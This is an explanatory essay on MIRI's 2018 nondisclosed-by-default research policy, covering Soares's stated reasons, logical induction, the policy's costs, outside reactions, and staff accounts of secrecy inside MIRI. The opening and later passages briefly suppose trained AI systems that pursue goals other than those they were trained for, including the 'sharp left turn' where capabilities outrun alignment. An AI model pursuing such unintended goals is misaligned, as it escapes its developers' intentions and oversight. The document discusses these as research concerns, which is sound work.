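Companies train nearly all modern AI with gradient descent. A program measures how wrong a neural network's answers are, adjusts millions of numbers inside the network to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. MIRI's complaint was that this works without anyone understanding the result. Evolution similarly selected people for passing on their genes, yet people invented birth control. Soares feared that a network trained hard towards one goal might likewise end up pursuing a different one. MIRI wanted a method as widely applicable as gradient descent but easier to aim at a chosen goal. It wasn't trying to beat existing methods on speed, and Soares said its algorithms wouldn't be recognizing cat pictures anytime soon.

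A general method of optimisation would interest anyone building AI if somebody later made it fast. The engineering work could therefore have advanced capabilities fairly directly, and it is much harder to see how most of the theory would. This fits MIRI's decision to keep publishing a good deal of theory while keeping the technical side of the engineering private.

### Deconfusion

Soares said both programmes aimed at what he called deconfusion, which meant making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. At ten he was baffled that 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and wondered what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. He said the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as baffled. By twenty he was no longer confused, although he was less clever than Georg Cantor, the mathematician who did much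 to clarify the subject. Soares's explanation was that someone who reaches a clear idea can pass it on to less clever people.

Soares's main historical example was electromagnetism. Michael Faraday discovered much about electricity and magnetism by following an intuition that he could express only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read that work, invented a mathematical language for it, and reduced it to three lines, which let physicists learn the theory accurately and build on it. Soares thought that MIRI's understanding of alignment was, at best, at the stage of Faraday's notebooks. Since working scientists could reasonably skip the notebooks and wait for the equations, he saw little point in urging anyone to study MIRI's work at that stage.

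The problem with this comparison is that Maxwell could write the equations because he had read Faraday's work, and he didn't work for Faraday. If Faraday had shown his notes only to colleagues at his own institution, Maxwell would have had to be one of them to see the notes. MIRI's version works if the person who will eventually distil the ideas is already on the staff or can be persuaded to join. Soares did suggest that outside researchers who cared about deconfusion get in touch or apply for a job, but finding that person is a lot to expect of a small nonprofit's recruitment.

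### The rule

"Nondisclosed-by-default" meant that most results discovered within MIRI would remain internal "unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". Such a decision would usually rest on "a specific anticipated safety upside".

The second condition required somebody to name a benefit before a result was released, whereas an ordinary publication review requires somebody to name a danger before a result is held back. A harmless, mildly interesting result would therefore stay private under MIRI's rule, even if nobody there was worried about it. But the words "most" and "usually" left plenty of room for exceptions, and Soares didn't specify who would make the decisions or how long a result could wait.

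He was more specific about the closed rooms and retreats that MIRI had been trying out, where everyone knew that nothing they said would leave, except perhaps after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everybody's active support. Each person present effectively had a veto, so many harmless ideas would be kept secret along with the dangerous ones. That may be acceptable for brainstorming, since most of what people say in a brainstorm isn't worth publishing.

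The rule grew out of a more limited one from 2017, when MIRI said it would keep only its new exploratory work non-public, at least until late that year, and then reassess. Staff said the aim was to avoid shortening timelines and to spare researchers from thinking through the safety tradeoffs of every new result. They also mentioned that writing things up takes time, but added in a footnote that the benefits of writing would often outweigh this. A year and a half later, Soares extended the rule to most of MIRI's research and treated the effort of explaining that research as one of the main things slowing it down.

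### Five reasons, mostly about speed

Soares gave five reasons for the policy. Some are about the risk that MIRI's insights could help somebody build dangerous AI. Others are about MIRI's productivity and would apply even to a group whose research posed no danger.

| Reason | Kind | Does it need MIRI's results to be dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI is in a hurry to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity | Productivity | No |
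| Outsiders would get little from half-confused thoughts | Productivity | No |
| MIRI will have insights faster if it isn't explaining and justifying them to a wide audience | Productivity | No |
| Deconfusion might lead to capabilities, and researchers think more freely when they needn't worry about that | Hazard and productivity | Yes for the hazard; for the free thinking, only that they worry |
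| Even when a fear turns out to be silly, it is better to examine it before publishing than before telling colleagues | Productivity | No, only that they worry |

The risk of spreading hazardous information accounts for half of one of the five reasons Soares gives for the policy. Pointing out that no MIRI theorem had ever helped anyone build an AI system would therefore not rebut most of his reasons.

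MIRI's productivity reasons are weaker than they look because most of them are reasons not to write papers. They don't explain why a researcher shouldn't spend a few minutes putting rough notes online. Even if outsiders would get nothing from the notes, posting them would do no harm. To justify a rule against such quick sharing, MIRI had to rely on either the danger of spreading the ideas or the claim that researchers think worse when others might see their ideas.

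### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares made the case for the hazard with two analogies, one of which was interval arithmetic. A computer normally stores a number with a small rounding error and treats it as exact. In interval arithmetic, the computer stores a lower and an upper bound instead. If a square's area is between 3.9 and 4.1, interval arithmetic gives a side between about 1.97 and 2.03, and the true answer can't fall outside that range. Working out how to do this takes careful thought about errors, and the result is calculations that are trustworthy but no faster. If alignment insights turn out like this, they'll make AI safer without making it more powerful, and Soares said that MIRI should then spread them as widely as possible.

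Probability theory turned out differently. Nobody can sort cat pictures with probability theory alone, and a programmer can build a network that sorts them without thinking much about probability. But researchers relied on probability and statistics throughout the discovery of machine learning, and still use them to understand their algorithms. If alignment insights turn out like this, publishing them might help people build powerful AI in ways nobody could have foreseen when the insights were new. In that case, Soares thought it much less clear that distributing them widely would do any good.

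He then argued that MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of insight it had, because it might take five or ten years to see what ideas would follow from a given insight. He concluded that releases should be cautious and slow, perhaps very slow.

This is a reasonable argument for waiting, but it doesn't establish when to stop waiting. Soares wrote that many insights near alignment are "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless", but almost any deep piece of mathematics might turn out like probability theory, and a researcher can never prove that a result won't. The analogy also suggests the danger can take centuries to arrive. Pascal and Fermat worked out the beginnings of probability theory in letters of 1654, about three and a half centuries before neural networks became good at recognising cats.

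Soares saw part of this difficulty. If AGI was close and would come from deep learning (training large neural networks by gradient descent), MIRI's abstract results had little time to influence capabilities. Most of their value would come from applying them directly to the systems companies were already building. So the hazard argument is weak on short timelines. He kept the argument anyway because people at MIRI disagreed about timelines, and he didn't want to commit to a policy that was "safe only in worlds where timelines are short".

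In 2017, MIRI's researchers raised their probability of AGI before 2035, but in aggregate they still thought there was a medium-to-high chance that it would take longer.

As reasons for secrecy, MIRI's hurry therefore matters most if AGI is near, and the hazard matters most if it is decades away. An organisation unsure of the date can consistently hold both. But short timelines also make secrecy more harmful. If AGI is ten years away and MIRI withholds an idea for six, other researchers have four years to learn it, test it and get it into somebody's training process. Soares granted that late release gives others less time to build on a result and makes them likelier to waste effort rediscovering it.

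### Do researchers hold back ideas they might have to publish?

Soares's more unusual claim in the post was that many MIRI researchers flinched away from insights if they hadn't thought through the implications for capabilities. They usually hadn't, because doing so takes a lot of effort. He believed that they were therefore avoiding a wide range of ideas, possibly including most of the deep ones they were looking for. In his view, looking only for ideas that are fine to share with everybody rules out everything that is only probably safe.

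The evidence was self-reported. Soares and others said they flinched away from ideas, and researchers at MIRI's closed retreats and in its closed rooms said that they thought more freely and that their brainstorming went further.

These reports are some evidence, because the people making them were describing their own experience, but MIRI had no comparison group. A retreat also takes people away from email and errands and puts them in a room with colleagues who are excited about the same problem. Mathematicians often say they thought unusually well at ordinary workshops, where nothing is secret. To find out what secrecy adds, MIRI would have needed equally isolated retreats with no promise of secrecy, and a measure of the ideas other than how the brainstorming felt.

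Working in private also removed both the worry that an idea might do harm and ordinary self-consciousness. Soares wrote that it's hard to appreciate how much effort goes into imagining how your research will look to other people until you've spent a while in a room where nobody else will see it. He compared this to startups that work in secret before they launch. A simpler remedy for self-consciousness than a policy covering most of an organisation's research is to let people keep drafts private until they're happy with them. Soares didn't consider the gain in focus a major reason for the policy on its own.

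Researchers' fear of doing harm must depend on how dangerous they think their ideas are, and MIRI encouraged its staff to judge this conservatively. People who have learned to treat any insight as a possible disaster may be relieved to hear that nobody will publish it. The policy may help them, but another remedy would be to persuade them that most of their ideas are harmless.

The claim also resonated with someone outside MIRI, David Manheim, a LessWrong user who knew about biosecurity. He said people in that field avoid discussing how to prevent certain attacks for fear of giving attackers ideas, and he thought that separating what you think about from what you discuss has a real downside. But his remark also counts against the claim, since researchers who can think freely in private must still keep the two separate when they talk to outsiders.

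### The check on logical induction

MIRI had already faced this with one of its best-known results, logical induction, which is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, since a mathematical statement is either certainly true or certainly false. Yet mathematicians often call an unproved statement "probably true" and seem to mean something by it.

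Scott Garrabrant, who had the central idea behind logical induction, recounts its origins in *History of the Development of Logical Induction*. One of his early goals was to pass a test about the first digits of numbers too large to compute. About 30% of such digits tend to be 1, so a reasoner who can't work out the digit should give a 30% probability that it is 1. He also wanted the probabilities to settle over time and be consistent with each other, so that, for instance, the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 100%.

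Garrabrant had one algorithm for each goal and couldn't combine them. Walking to work in February 2016, he thought of a betting market. Each day the algorithm sets a price for every statement, and a bet on a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. Gamblers start with a limited amount of money and can bet whenever they like. The algorithm is good if no gambler with a quickly computable strategy can make unlimited profits from it. If it always priced "the first digit is 1" at 50 cents, a gambler could bet against the statement every time and make about 20 cents a bet on average, indefinitely. An algorithm that meets the condition must therefore get the 30% right. Its prices must also be consistent, because another gambler could make unlimited profits from inconsistent ones. Both of Garrabrant's goals followed from this one condition, and within a day he and Jessica Taylor had shown that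 such a market exists.

Tidying up the theory of logical induction took another six months, and for much of that time MIRI wasn't sure whether to make it public. In a passage that Soares quoted in the 2018 post, Anna Salamon, who was president of CFAR and sat on MIRI's board, wrote that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure the theory wasn't dangerous, although it had only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. She said that MIRI had done something similar with Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which she thought an even more extreme example. Her point was that MIRI's behaviour would look mostly inane to somebody without the concept of deconfusion.

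MIRI did publish its work on logical induction, and nothing bad seems to have come of it. In 2018 Soares wrote that machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction and weren't supposed to. Later work on it has also stayed theoretical. For example, *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) is about how to assign probabilities to statements that nobody can settle.

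If the worry was that logical induction would soon help somebody build AI, it was a false alarm. Someone who accepts the analogy to probability theory can reply that eight years is too short a time to tell, and nobody can prove them wrong. But a hazard that takes many decades to appear hardly justifies a check lasting a few months, because the check couldn't detect it and the idea would be public for the rest of that time anyway. If the check was meant to find a nearer danger, it didn't find one.

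The 2018 rule might well have kept logical induction private. Soares said that it wasn't useful to the average machine learning researcher and that its value was in slightly improving MIRI's own understanding, which isn't much of a "specific anticipated safety upside". Yet he cited it among the successes as evidence that MIRI was good at this kind of research, and readers could check that claim because MIRI had published the result.

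Garrabrant's history is also some evidence against the view that alignment research goes better in private. He began with a LessWrong post in 2013. That December, he described his proposal to Abram Demski, a man from his local LessWrong meetup who was almost the only other person working on the problem. Demski had a better proposal, and the two started collaborating. Later, Garrabrant made writing public blog posts a large part of his motivation to do research. The final breakthrough happened inside MIRI, where colleagues could respond the same day, but it followed more than two years of talking to people, and he had not yet contacted MIRI when those conversations began.

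### The costs MIRI expected

Soares listed five costs of the policy and expected them to be substantial:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's insights.
- MIRI would get less useful feedback from visitors and outside scientists.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money.
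- Keeping secrets would bring social costs and a lot of logistical trouble.

He planned to work hard to offset some of the harm to recruitment, and wasn't very worried about slowing down outsiders. He expected MIRI to bear the full effects of reduced feedback, reduced funding and the work of maintaining the policy. He said all these drawbacks were why MIRI hadn't adopted the policy years earlier. By 2018 it had more money than before and no longer saw outreach as what it did best.

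Soares was not very worried about what outsiders would lose. He wrote that most people in the field looked at MIRI a bit oddly when its staff got excited about logical induction, and that he kept meeting people who had read the papers and misunderstood their purpose. Withholding research would have felt like a much greater loss, he wrote, if the rest of the world had been as concerned about its own confusion as MIRI was. This may be right about the average reader, but it overlooks the occasional reader like Demski, who would be very valuable.

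The policy made recruiting harder, and MIRI tried to compensate by meeting people in person. In 2018 it ran eight all-expenses-paid workshops for programmers and computer scientists. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) credits them with one full-time hire and four interns that year. MIRI added three research staff in 2018 and thought it would probably reach six to eight by the end of 2019, short of its target of ten.

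The policy hurt MIRI's funding less than expected, at least at first. Four days after the policy post, MIRI opened a fundraiser (MIRI, 2018) that brought in $946,981 from 345 donors, well above its basic target of $500,000 but below the $1.2 million it wanted for faster growth. In all of 2018 it raised about $5.1 million. That was 12% less than in 2017, and the number of new donors fell by 27%, but gifts of cryptocurrency at the top of a boom had inflated the 2017 figures. Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who helped with recruitment, said in 2019 that it wasn't clear the policy had affected donations at all, though he would have expected more people to stop giving.

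Two commenters described further drawbacks in a LessWrong thread that a MIRI staff member had started to discuss Bensinger (2018), *On MIRI's new research directions*. Donald Hobson thought MIRI had forgotten about beginners. He argued that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs weren't researchers yet, and that a bright student who might join MIRI in five years would want to read its work now. He suggested posting things once MIRI understood an area well enough to be confident it was safe, without turning them into papers, because "any rough scraps will still be read by the dedicated". The user TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems of limited ambition, said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights that MIRI already had, but understood the policy and thought it might be beneficial.

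A user called John_Maxwell gave a small example of the kind of feedback MIRI could lose by not publishing. He pointed out that MIRI used "optimization" both for finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function, as machine learning does, and for an agent's reshaping of the world to suit its preferences. He thought the two had little in common and that conflating them was causing MIRI unnecessary confusion. Whether or not he was right, he was able to point out a possible source of confusion to a group devoted to removing it because MIRI had published something for him to read.

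### What stayed public

MIRI continued to share some of its research. Garrabrant and Demski published *Embedded Agency*, an introduction to the agent foundations problems, in 2018, and MIRI's researchers and associates kept posting results about decision theory and related subjects. MIRI also kept hiring for this work, though much more slowly than for engineering.

Even here, secrecy made MIRI's progress harder to follow. Each year its staff had predicted their progress in each area on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), then scored the results. For 2018, Garrabrant predicted a 3 in both decision theory and the study of how a system can model a world that contains it. The published work scored a 2 and a 1, respectively. But more of the research had ended up private than he'd expected, so MIRI warned that the scores weren't a good guide to its overall progress. It decided not to register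 predictions for 2019 because it couldn't predict what it would disclose.

The clearest exception was Evan Hubinger, who joined MIRI in 2019 after an internship at OpenAI. He studied inner alignment, the problem of making sure that a trained system pursues the goal its makers trained it for. As an intern at MIRI, he had co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a public paper on that subject. When he announced his move, he said that his research would remain public by default and that MIRI had agreed his agenda was a reasonable exception. He thought that making AGI safe would take the work of a whole field, so researchers had to share their findings. He would still review his results before publishing them and hold back any that posed a meaningful risk of harm.

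In the discussion of his announcement, one defender of MIRI's policy described it much more loosely than the 2018 post had. They said that work should be made public, without any bureaucracy, if everybody on the project thought it obviously should be. In their view, the policy was meant to relieve researchers of pressure to publish too soon, not to overrule them once they had thought it through. They also expected many people in machine learning to call their own work obviously safe when it wasn't, because the field rewards publishing.

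On this reading the policy is far easier to defend. It gives people permission to keep quiet, which they may lack elsewhere, and burdens them little when they would rather share. But this reading is harder to reconcile with the requirement of a specific benefit, under which a harmless result stays private even if its discoverer would be happy to share it. How the policy worked for staff in practice would have depended a lot on what happened when they asked to publish something.

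### Reactions at the time

The policy was unusual for 2018. Computer scientists routinely put their papers online for free, often before peer review. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published that February, had asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold AI findings for security reasons. It noted that people who withheld results usually did so to protect intellectual property.

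Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, published six days after MIRI's announcement, called the move "the most extreme reaction we've seen yet" to worries about openness. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios it was useful for some organisation to take this step, if only because others could learn from the consequences. OpenAI had already said in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in future.

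On LessWrong, Ben Pace gave the most detailed response. He had been thinking about focus, and quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck on the three years he spent working alone in the 1940s, which taught him to trust his own judgement over that of any consensus. This persuaded Pace that MIRI's decision was quite sensible for research. He also called it "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building up a field of alignment research, but accepted that MIRI had chosen not to do those things for the next few years. (Grothendieck's example supports solitude better than secrecy, since he went on to publish thousands of pages.)

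Pace's two judgements are consistent only if someone else builds the field. Soares thought others were already doing this. Most of the world's safety work was, in his view, outreach of some kind, and three other dedicated teams, at Berkeley, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were working on technical alignment.

The wider argument intensified in February 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Many prominent researchers criticised the decision, and one suggested that it was either futile or a way to drum up publicity. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) attributes the dispute mostly to disagreements about how much harm would come from misuse and concentrated power, whether withholding research would work, and whether much more dangerous systems would arrive soon.

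The last of these led MIRI to a different conclusion. Whittlestone and Ovadya thought that if dangerous systems were coming soon, the field had more reason to develop careful publication norms now. MIRI thought that if AGI was near, its own abstract results were less hazardous. They differed because they were worried about different things. People can misuse a company's capable model today, while MIRI's ideas might matter after a long chain of further discoveries.

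Whittlestone and Ovadya also argued that a field which restricts publication needs settled procedures for who decides and how. Otherwise a laboratory could use the fear of misuse as an excuse for keeping its advances to itself. MIRI had little commercial reason to do that, but it left the same questions open. In its post, MIRI was frank about the drawbacks of nondisclosure but said almost nothing about who would decide when to end it.

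## What researchers reported about secrecy inside MIRI

The 2018 post was about what MIRI would share with outsiders, which is separate from how much its staff could tell each other. An organisation that publishes nothing can still let its staff discuss everything among themselves, or it can apply a need-to-know rule, under which colleagues learn of a project only if their own work requires it.

Some of MIRI's reasons for secrecy towards the public depend on openness between colleagues. Researchers at the closed retreats said they thought more freely because they could say anything to each other. If a result is never shared outside MIRI, only colleagues can find mistakes in it. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the ideal as a single organisation for the best researchers, "open on the inside, closed to the outside",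 and complained that MIRI hadn't lived up to it.

Most of the public evidence about secrecy inside MIRI comes from two periods. Jessica Taylor, who helped Garrabrant prove that logical induction was possible, described MIRI in 2017. Thomas Kwa and three teammates wrote about a project that Soares mentored in 2022 and 2023. Soares replied to both accounts, and so did many people who had never worked at MIRI, including Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher whom MIRI funded.

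| Person | Connection with MIRI | When they wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Jessica Taylor | Researcher, 2015 to 2017 | October and December 2021 |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Research associate, not an employee | 2021 |
| Thomas Kwa | On the team from September 2022 to September 2023, quarter-time after March | September 2023 |
| Peter Barnett and Vivek Hebbar | On the team from the start | September 2023 |
| Jeremy Gillen | Joined the team in May 2023 | September 2023 |
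| Nate Soares | Taylor's boss, later the team's mentor | 2021 and 2023 |

Everyone here except Kosoy was describing their own workplace, so these accounts are good evidence of how the rules felt and how people explained them. They are much weaker evidence of whether the rules slowed the research, because MIRI had no similar team working without the rules.

The accounts also depend on who chose to write. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Taylor said she had kept quiet for years, largely out of fear. She found it easier to speak after a former member of Leverage Research, another Bay Area group, published a critical account of it that readers received well. Taylor organised much of her post as a comparison with that account and said it had helped prompt her memory, so it may also have influenced what she remembered. Staff who were content with MIRI's secrecy had less reason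 to write, and some who disliked it may have felt bound to keep quiet. Raemon, who interviewed Kwa in the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues, said there was a "confidentiality-cloud" around every conversation he'd had on the subject, so he didn't know many details.

### Taylor's account of 2017

Taylor turned down a job at Google to join MIRI. She considers some of the research she did there her best, and she wrote in 2021 that she wasn't sad about the choice. But she said that around 2017, as MIRI's leaders came to expect AGI sooner, the organisation became very secretive. Many of her colleagues were working on secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them.

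Taylor reported that MIRI told her and other researchers not even to ask each other what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might then have to reveal that they were on one. Researchers were instead supposed to discuss their projects with an executive, who could connect people doing similar things. Taylor's second post, *Occupational Infohazards*, published on 18 December 2021, names the executive as Soares.

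The events Taylor described came before the nondisclosed-by-default rule, which MIRI announced the year after she left. In 2017, MIRI's official position was that only its new exploratory work would stay private. Her account therefore isn't evidence of how the 2018 policy worked, though it suggests that secrecy between colleagues came before most of the secrecy towards the public.

She also said she was discouraged from writing a blog post estimating when people would build advanced AI, on the grounds that a real conversation about this among rationalists would make AI come sooner. She later published forecasting work similar to what she had planned and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was. Nobody pressed her to sign a nondisclosure agreement, although she said MIRI had pressed its members to sign one years earlier, during a legal dispute.

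This restriction is the hardest of those she describes to defend on grounds of hazard. MIRI itself had told readers about its researchers' timelines that same year. Taylor also thought AGI was further away than MIRI's leaders did, and a post saying so would be unlikely to start a race.

Some of what MIRI kept secret seems to have had little to do with capabilities. Taylor said it withheld some mathematics about extortion and precommitment, which means binding yourself in advance so that others have to adapt. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses, a driver can force the other to swerve by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. MIRI's leaders were considering models of agents that use such tactics on each other, and Taylor thought their secrecy about the details was in line with Yudkowsky's reaction to Roko's post. She said they mostly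 didn't specify what harm the mathematics would do. They may have had a good reason for the secrecy, but it isn't among the five that Soares gave in 2018.

Her broader complaint was that researchers couldn't judge whether the secrecy was necessary, because the information they needed was also secret. She links this atmosphere to severe distress she suffered in 2017, but others dispute her account of its causes.

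### What Soares remembered

In his reply to the first post, Soares wrote that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them. But he recognised some of the conversations she described and felt that she had misunderstood him, which he said had happened regularly before she left. He endorsed a comment by the LessWrong user orthonormal as more or less matching his own recollections. He was also uneasy about replying, since people might not air complaints if they expected a former employer to criticise them for it.

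Soares also replied to the second post, after checking that Taylor didn't mind. With her permission, LessWrong's moderators had chosen that discussion to test separate votes on a comment's quality and on whether readers agreed with it, as *Experimental Two-Axis Voting* explains.

Soares described how the secrecy between colleagues had come about. Various researchers wanted to do some closed research, and there was a lot of discussion about what that should cover. A project's leader could keep its results and direction private. It was harder to decide whether to hide who was on a project. If most teams named their members freely, a researcher who refused to answer would stand out, so one team's openness could expose another. Soares recalled that people kept coming back to these questions, and that he tried to return them to the research by saying something like "come to me if you're having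 trouble".

Taylor remembered it differently. She said she heard about the rule at a meeting, as an instruction from above, and thought it bad enough to complain about. She thought MIRI might have changed it afterwards. She acknowledged that not everyone remembered the rule, but said Yudkowsky hadn't disagreed, in a recent conversation, that it had been the policy at some point.

Both accounts have MIRI's staff worrying about whether to reveal who was on which project, and both have Soares as the person to go to. They differ on whether going to him was an order. When a boss says "come to me" in a conversation about secrecy, an employee can easily mistake an offer for an instruction, so it is possible that neither person misremembered much.

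Taylor and Soares also disagreed, for a similar reason, about a conversation on AGI. Taylor had written that Soares told her the pieces needed to make AGI were probably already public, refused to say how to put them together because that would be dangerous, and encouraged her to work it out for herself. She took this to imply that MIRI knew of a workable design. Soares thought she was referring to an argument in which she claimed that AGI wouldn't arrive in their lifetimes. He said he had replied that, for all anyone knew, the missing insights were already in the literature, and he denied saying he had identified them. Taylor then edited her post to record that he hadn't meant the insights were likely to be public already, though she still thought her reading had been reasonable at the time.

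Others in the discussion made the same criticism of the post. A non-technical MIRI employee, who had never overlapped with Taylor and wasn't speaking for MIRI, complained that her summary mixed her observations with her interpretations. A commenter suggested that instead of writing that somebody said X, she should write that they said things she interpreted to mean X.

Taylor's report of the rule against asking is better supported than her report of the AGI conversation. She says the rule applied to all the researchers, gives the reason MIRI offered for it, and remembers contesting it. Soares also remembers a debate about hiding who was on each project, and such a rule could have come from that debate.

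### Was this ordinary secrecy?

Many LessWrong readers were shocked that MIRI would keep secrets from its own researchers. One, who had no objection to keeping clever ideas about AGI off the public internet, called it "nuts". This reader argued that the people at MIRI presumably understood how hard alignment was, and that anyone who wanted such people to have an advantage over everyone else should want them to be able to talk to each other without asking permission.

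Another commenter answered that the reader was wrongly dividing people into trustworthy ones, who get all the secrets, and untrustworthy ones, who get none. Even very reliable people sometimes make mistakes, so armies, intelligence agencies and computer security teams give each person only the information they need, which limits the damage from a mistake. Ordinary companies do the same with personnel complaints and unpublished profit figures.

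Secrecy makes leaks less likely but also limits who can help whom, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose MIRI has twenty researchers and each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of letting it slip in a given year. The chance of a leak that year is about 18% if all twenty know the secret, and about 4% if only the four people on the project do. But dividing the researchers into five closed teams of four would also reduce the number of pairs who might help each other from 190 to 30. That would probably be a good trade for a weapon design but a terrible one for a half-finished theorem, and most research at MIRI was presumably closer to the theorem.

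A commenter familiar with classified work said that, if MIRI's secrets really needed keeping, its rules sounded quite normal. On military projects, staff can't mention classified matters to a colleague who has no need to know, and they can't admit that some projects exist. They may not even say certain pairs of harmless words together. Anyone unsure whether something is classified should ask a superior, much as Taylor said researchers had to ask Soares. The commenter admitted having no idea how MIRI had implemented its rules.

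Taylor replied that some secrecy between coworkers could be reasonable, but that this rule protected almost nothing. It hid only who was currently on a secret project, and an outsider would learn more about AI by reading more AI papers than by knowing that. She argued that a rule letting people say they were on a secret project, without saying which one, would have been better in every respect. She inferred that the actual rule must have had some other purpose.

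Silence can reveal that work has become secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that their work was now secret. But MIRI had already announced in 2017 that it was doing private research, so a spy didn't need to catch anyone being evasive to learn this. Taylor has the better argument about whether the rule was a good one. Her inference about motives is weaker, since researchers who had never run a secrecy system could easily design a bad one by accident. Soares's description of people repeatedly revisiting the question makes that quite plausible.

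A few commenters suggested more innocent explanations. One thought that many researchers liked this much secrecy because saying nothing was simpler than keeping track of what they could say. Taylor answered that the rule had been mandatory. Another thought that an organisation should set up secrecy before it has a dangerous secret, because afterwards may be too late, and that the early years are a good time to find faults in the system. This fits the timing, but it is a defence only if somebody fixes the faults. If MIRI changed the rule after Taylor complained, as she suspected, that would count in its favour.

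Another commenter said that if MIRI planned to build AGI on its own, the plan probably needed a high degree of secrecy to work, because intelligence agencies would certainly try to break into an organisation they believed was a year or two from AGI. But the commenter doubted that MIRI could build AGI before companies like DeepMind, especially if its researchers weren't talking to each other.

Kosoy was more sympathetic to MIRI than most of its critics. She thought that its leaders were probably acting in good faith and that it had produced valuable public research. But the rule on secrecy between colleagues worried her more than anything else in Taylor's first post. She accepted that there might be secrets only some employees should know, but requiring researchers to go through an executive because even a project's existence was too dangerous to mention seemed to her "very extreme".

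She also learned of the rule only from a blog post four years later, although she received money from MIRI and had followed its work closely enough to have doubts about its secrecy already. She wanted MIRI's supporters to know about such rules. She thought technical ideas might need protecting, but she wanted more openness about management and high-level plans. Knowing that an organisation forbids its staff to ask each other questions doesn't help anyone build an AI. If MIRI had published the rule in 2017, it would have revealed nothing sensitive and would have heard these objections while it could still act on them.

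### One bubble, with the mentor's ideas outside it

By 2022 at least one team had a different arrangement. Hebbar had been trying to think concretely about the "sharp left turn", Soares's name for the possibility that an AI's capabilities will suddenly generalise much further than its alignment does. He asked Soares to mentor him and some friends. Kwa joined because he was impressed by Hebbar and hoped the collaboration would lead to something unusually good.

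Kwa described the secrecy rules as "one info bubble for the project". Team members could talk to each other inside the bubble, but they needed Soares's approval to take ideas he had shared with them outside it. They could share their own ideas as they saw fit. This is much closer to the ideal of internal openness than the rule Taylor described.

But Soares kept many of his ideas out of the bubble. Kwa said Soares wouldn't tell the team about most of his concrete models of how thinking works, because they were too close to capabilities insights. Some of these models concerned why a sharp left turn would happen, so the team was trying to understand the hypothesis without hearing all of Soares's reasons for believing it.

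As Kwa understood Soares's reasoning, telling the team more would have some benefit. But if they were good at research, they could do good work without Soares's models, and they were unlikely enough to succeed that the benefit didn't justify the risk. This reasoning doesn't cover a team that would succeed with help and fail without it. Suppose the team had a 2% chance of an important result on its own and a 10% chance if it knew what Soares knew. Success would be unlikely either way, yet most of the project's value would depend on telling them. Soares may have thought his models would make much less difference than that. Kwa thought the project would have been more likely to succeed with them, but he wasn't sure that it would have.

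Bird Concept compared MIRI to the Manhattan Project, where General Groves wanted scientists to work on separate pieces so that few could see the whole. Bird Concept had heard similar complaints from past MIRI employees, who found it hard to build a component without knowing what it was for. Kwa had heard them too, but said his team's difficulty was different. The team had to find a way to solve some part of the problem from scratch, without the models, and had not been assigned a piece of the work.

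### Whose idea is it?

Under the rule, Soares's ideas needed his approval and the team's own ideas didn't. Bird Concept asked how anyone could apply it. If Soares suggested an abstract way of looking at something, and a team member used it to reach an insight about agent foundations, Bird Concept asked whose insight that would be.

Kwa said this had been a real problem because the purpose of the project was to absorb the way Soares thought, which was exactly what they were meant to keep from reaching the leading AI companies. Before sharing anything, they would have needed a long conversation about which ideas each insight touched on and which other ideas those came from. He thought this had strongly discouraged them from sharing anything.

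This is probably the most useful part of his testimony, because it would happen under any similar rule, whatever the people were like. A rule that covers a document or an algorithm is easy to follow, because everybody knows what it covers. When the secret is a way of thinking, it affects everything the person does afterwards, and the only safe course is to say nothing. Commercial secrecy has the same difficulty when engineers change jobs, which is one reason companies try to protect particular designs and formulas.

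Secrecy still affected what Kwa shared after the work ended. In a September 2023 dialogue, he said he was less worried about sharing most things because the team had tried for a year without producing any impressive research. But when describing how to do deconfusion research, he said he was leaving things out because he wasn't sure how much Soares would think was fine to share.

He also thought that the caution had rested on too little evidence. As he described the theory behind it, Soares and Yudkowsky had a mindset that was good for both capabilities and alignment. If the team talked to other alignment researchers, the mindset would spread among them and eventually reach OpenAI, where it would speed up capabilities. Every step is possible, but Kwa's team was absorbing this mindset directly from Soares and couldn't get results with it. (Kwa would have preferred to be public by default until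 the team started getting impressive results.)

Soares described his own position more modestly than Kwa did. He thought he might have ideas that could speed up capabilities if he put his mind to it, but said this was very different from being confident that any of them worked, since most ideas don't. This makes his caution more reasonable than it is in Kwa's version, but also harder to check, because a person can always have an untested idea that might work.

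Kwa also wished the team had heard from an outside critic sooner. Shortly before the dialogue, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, who had recruited for MIRI in the early days of the policy and by then worked elsewhere. Shlegeris pointed out so many problems with their research, and with their account of how it would help, that Kwa said he would have left earlier if he had heard them earlier. The main problem was that their ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for many easy discoveries to be left.

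An outsider could raise that objection without hearing anything dangerous. Raising it requires only a rough idea of what a team is trying and some knowledge of what others have tried. Kwa doesn't say why the conversation came so late. The secrecy rules may have made an earlier one less likely, since people who are unsure what they can say tend not to ask for advice.

### The rest of the team

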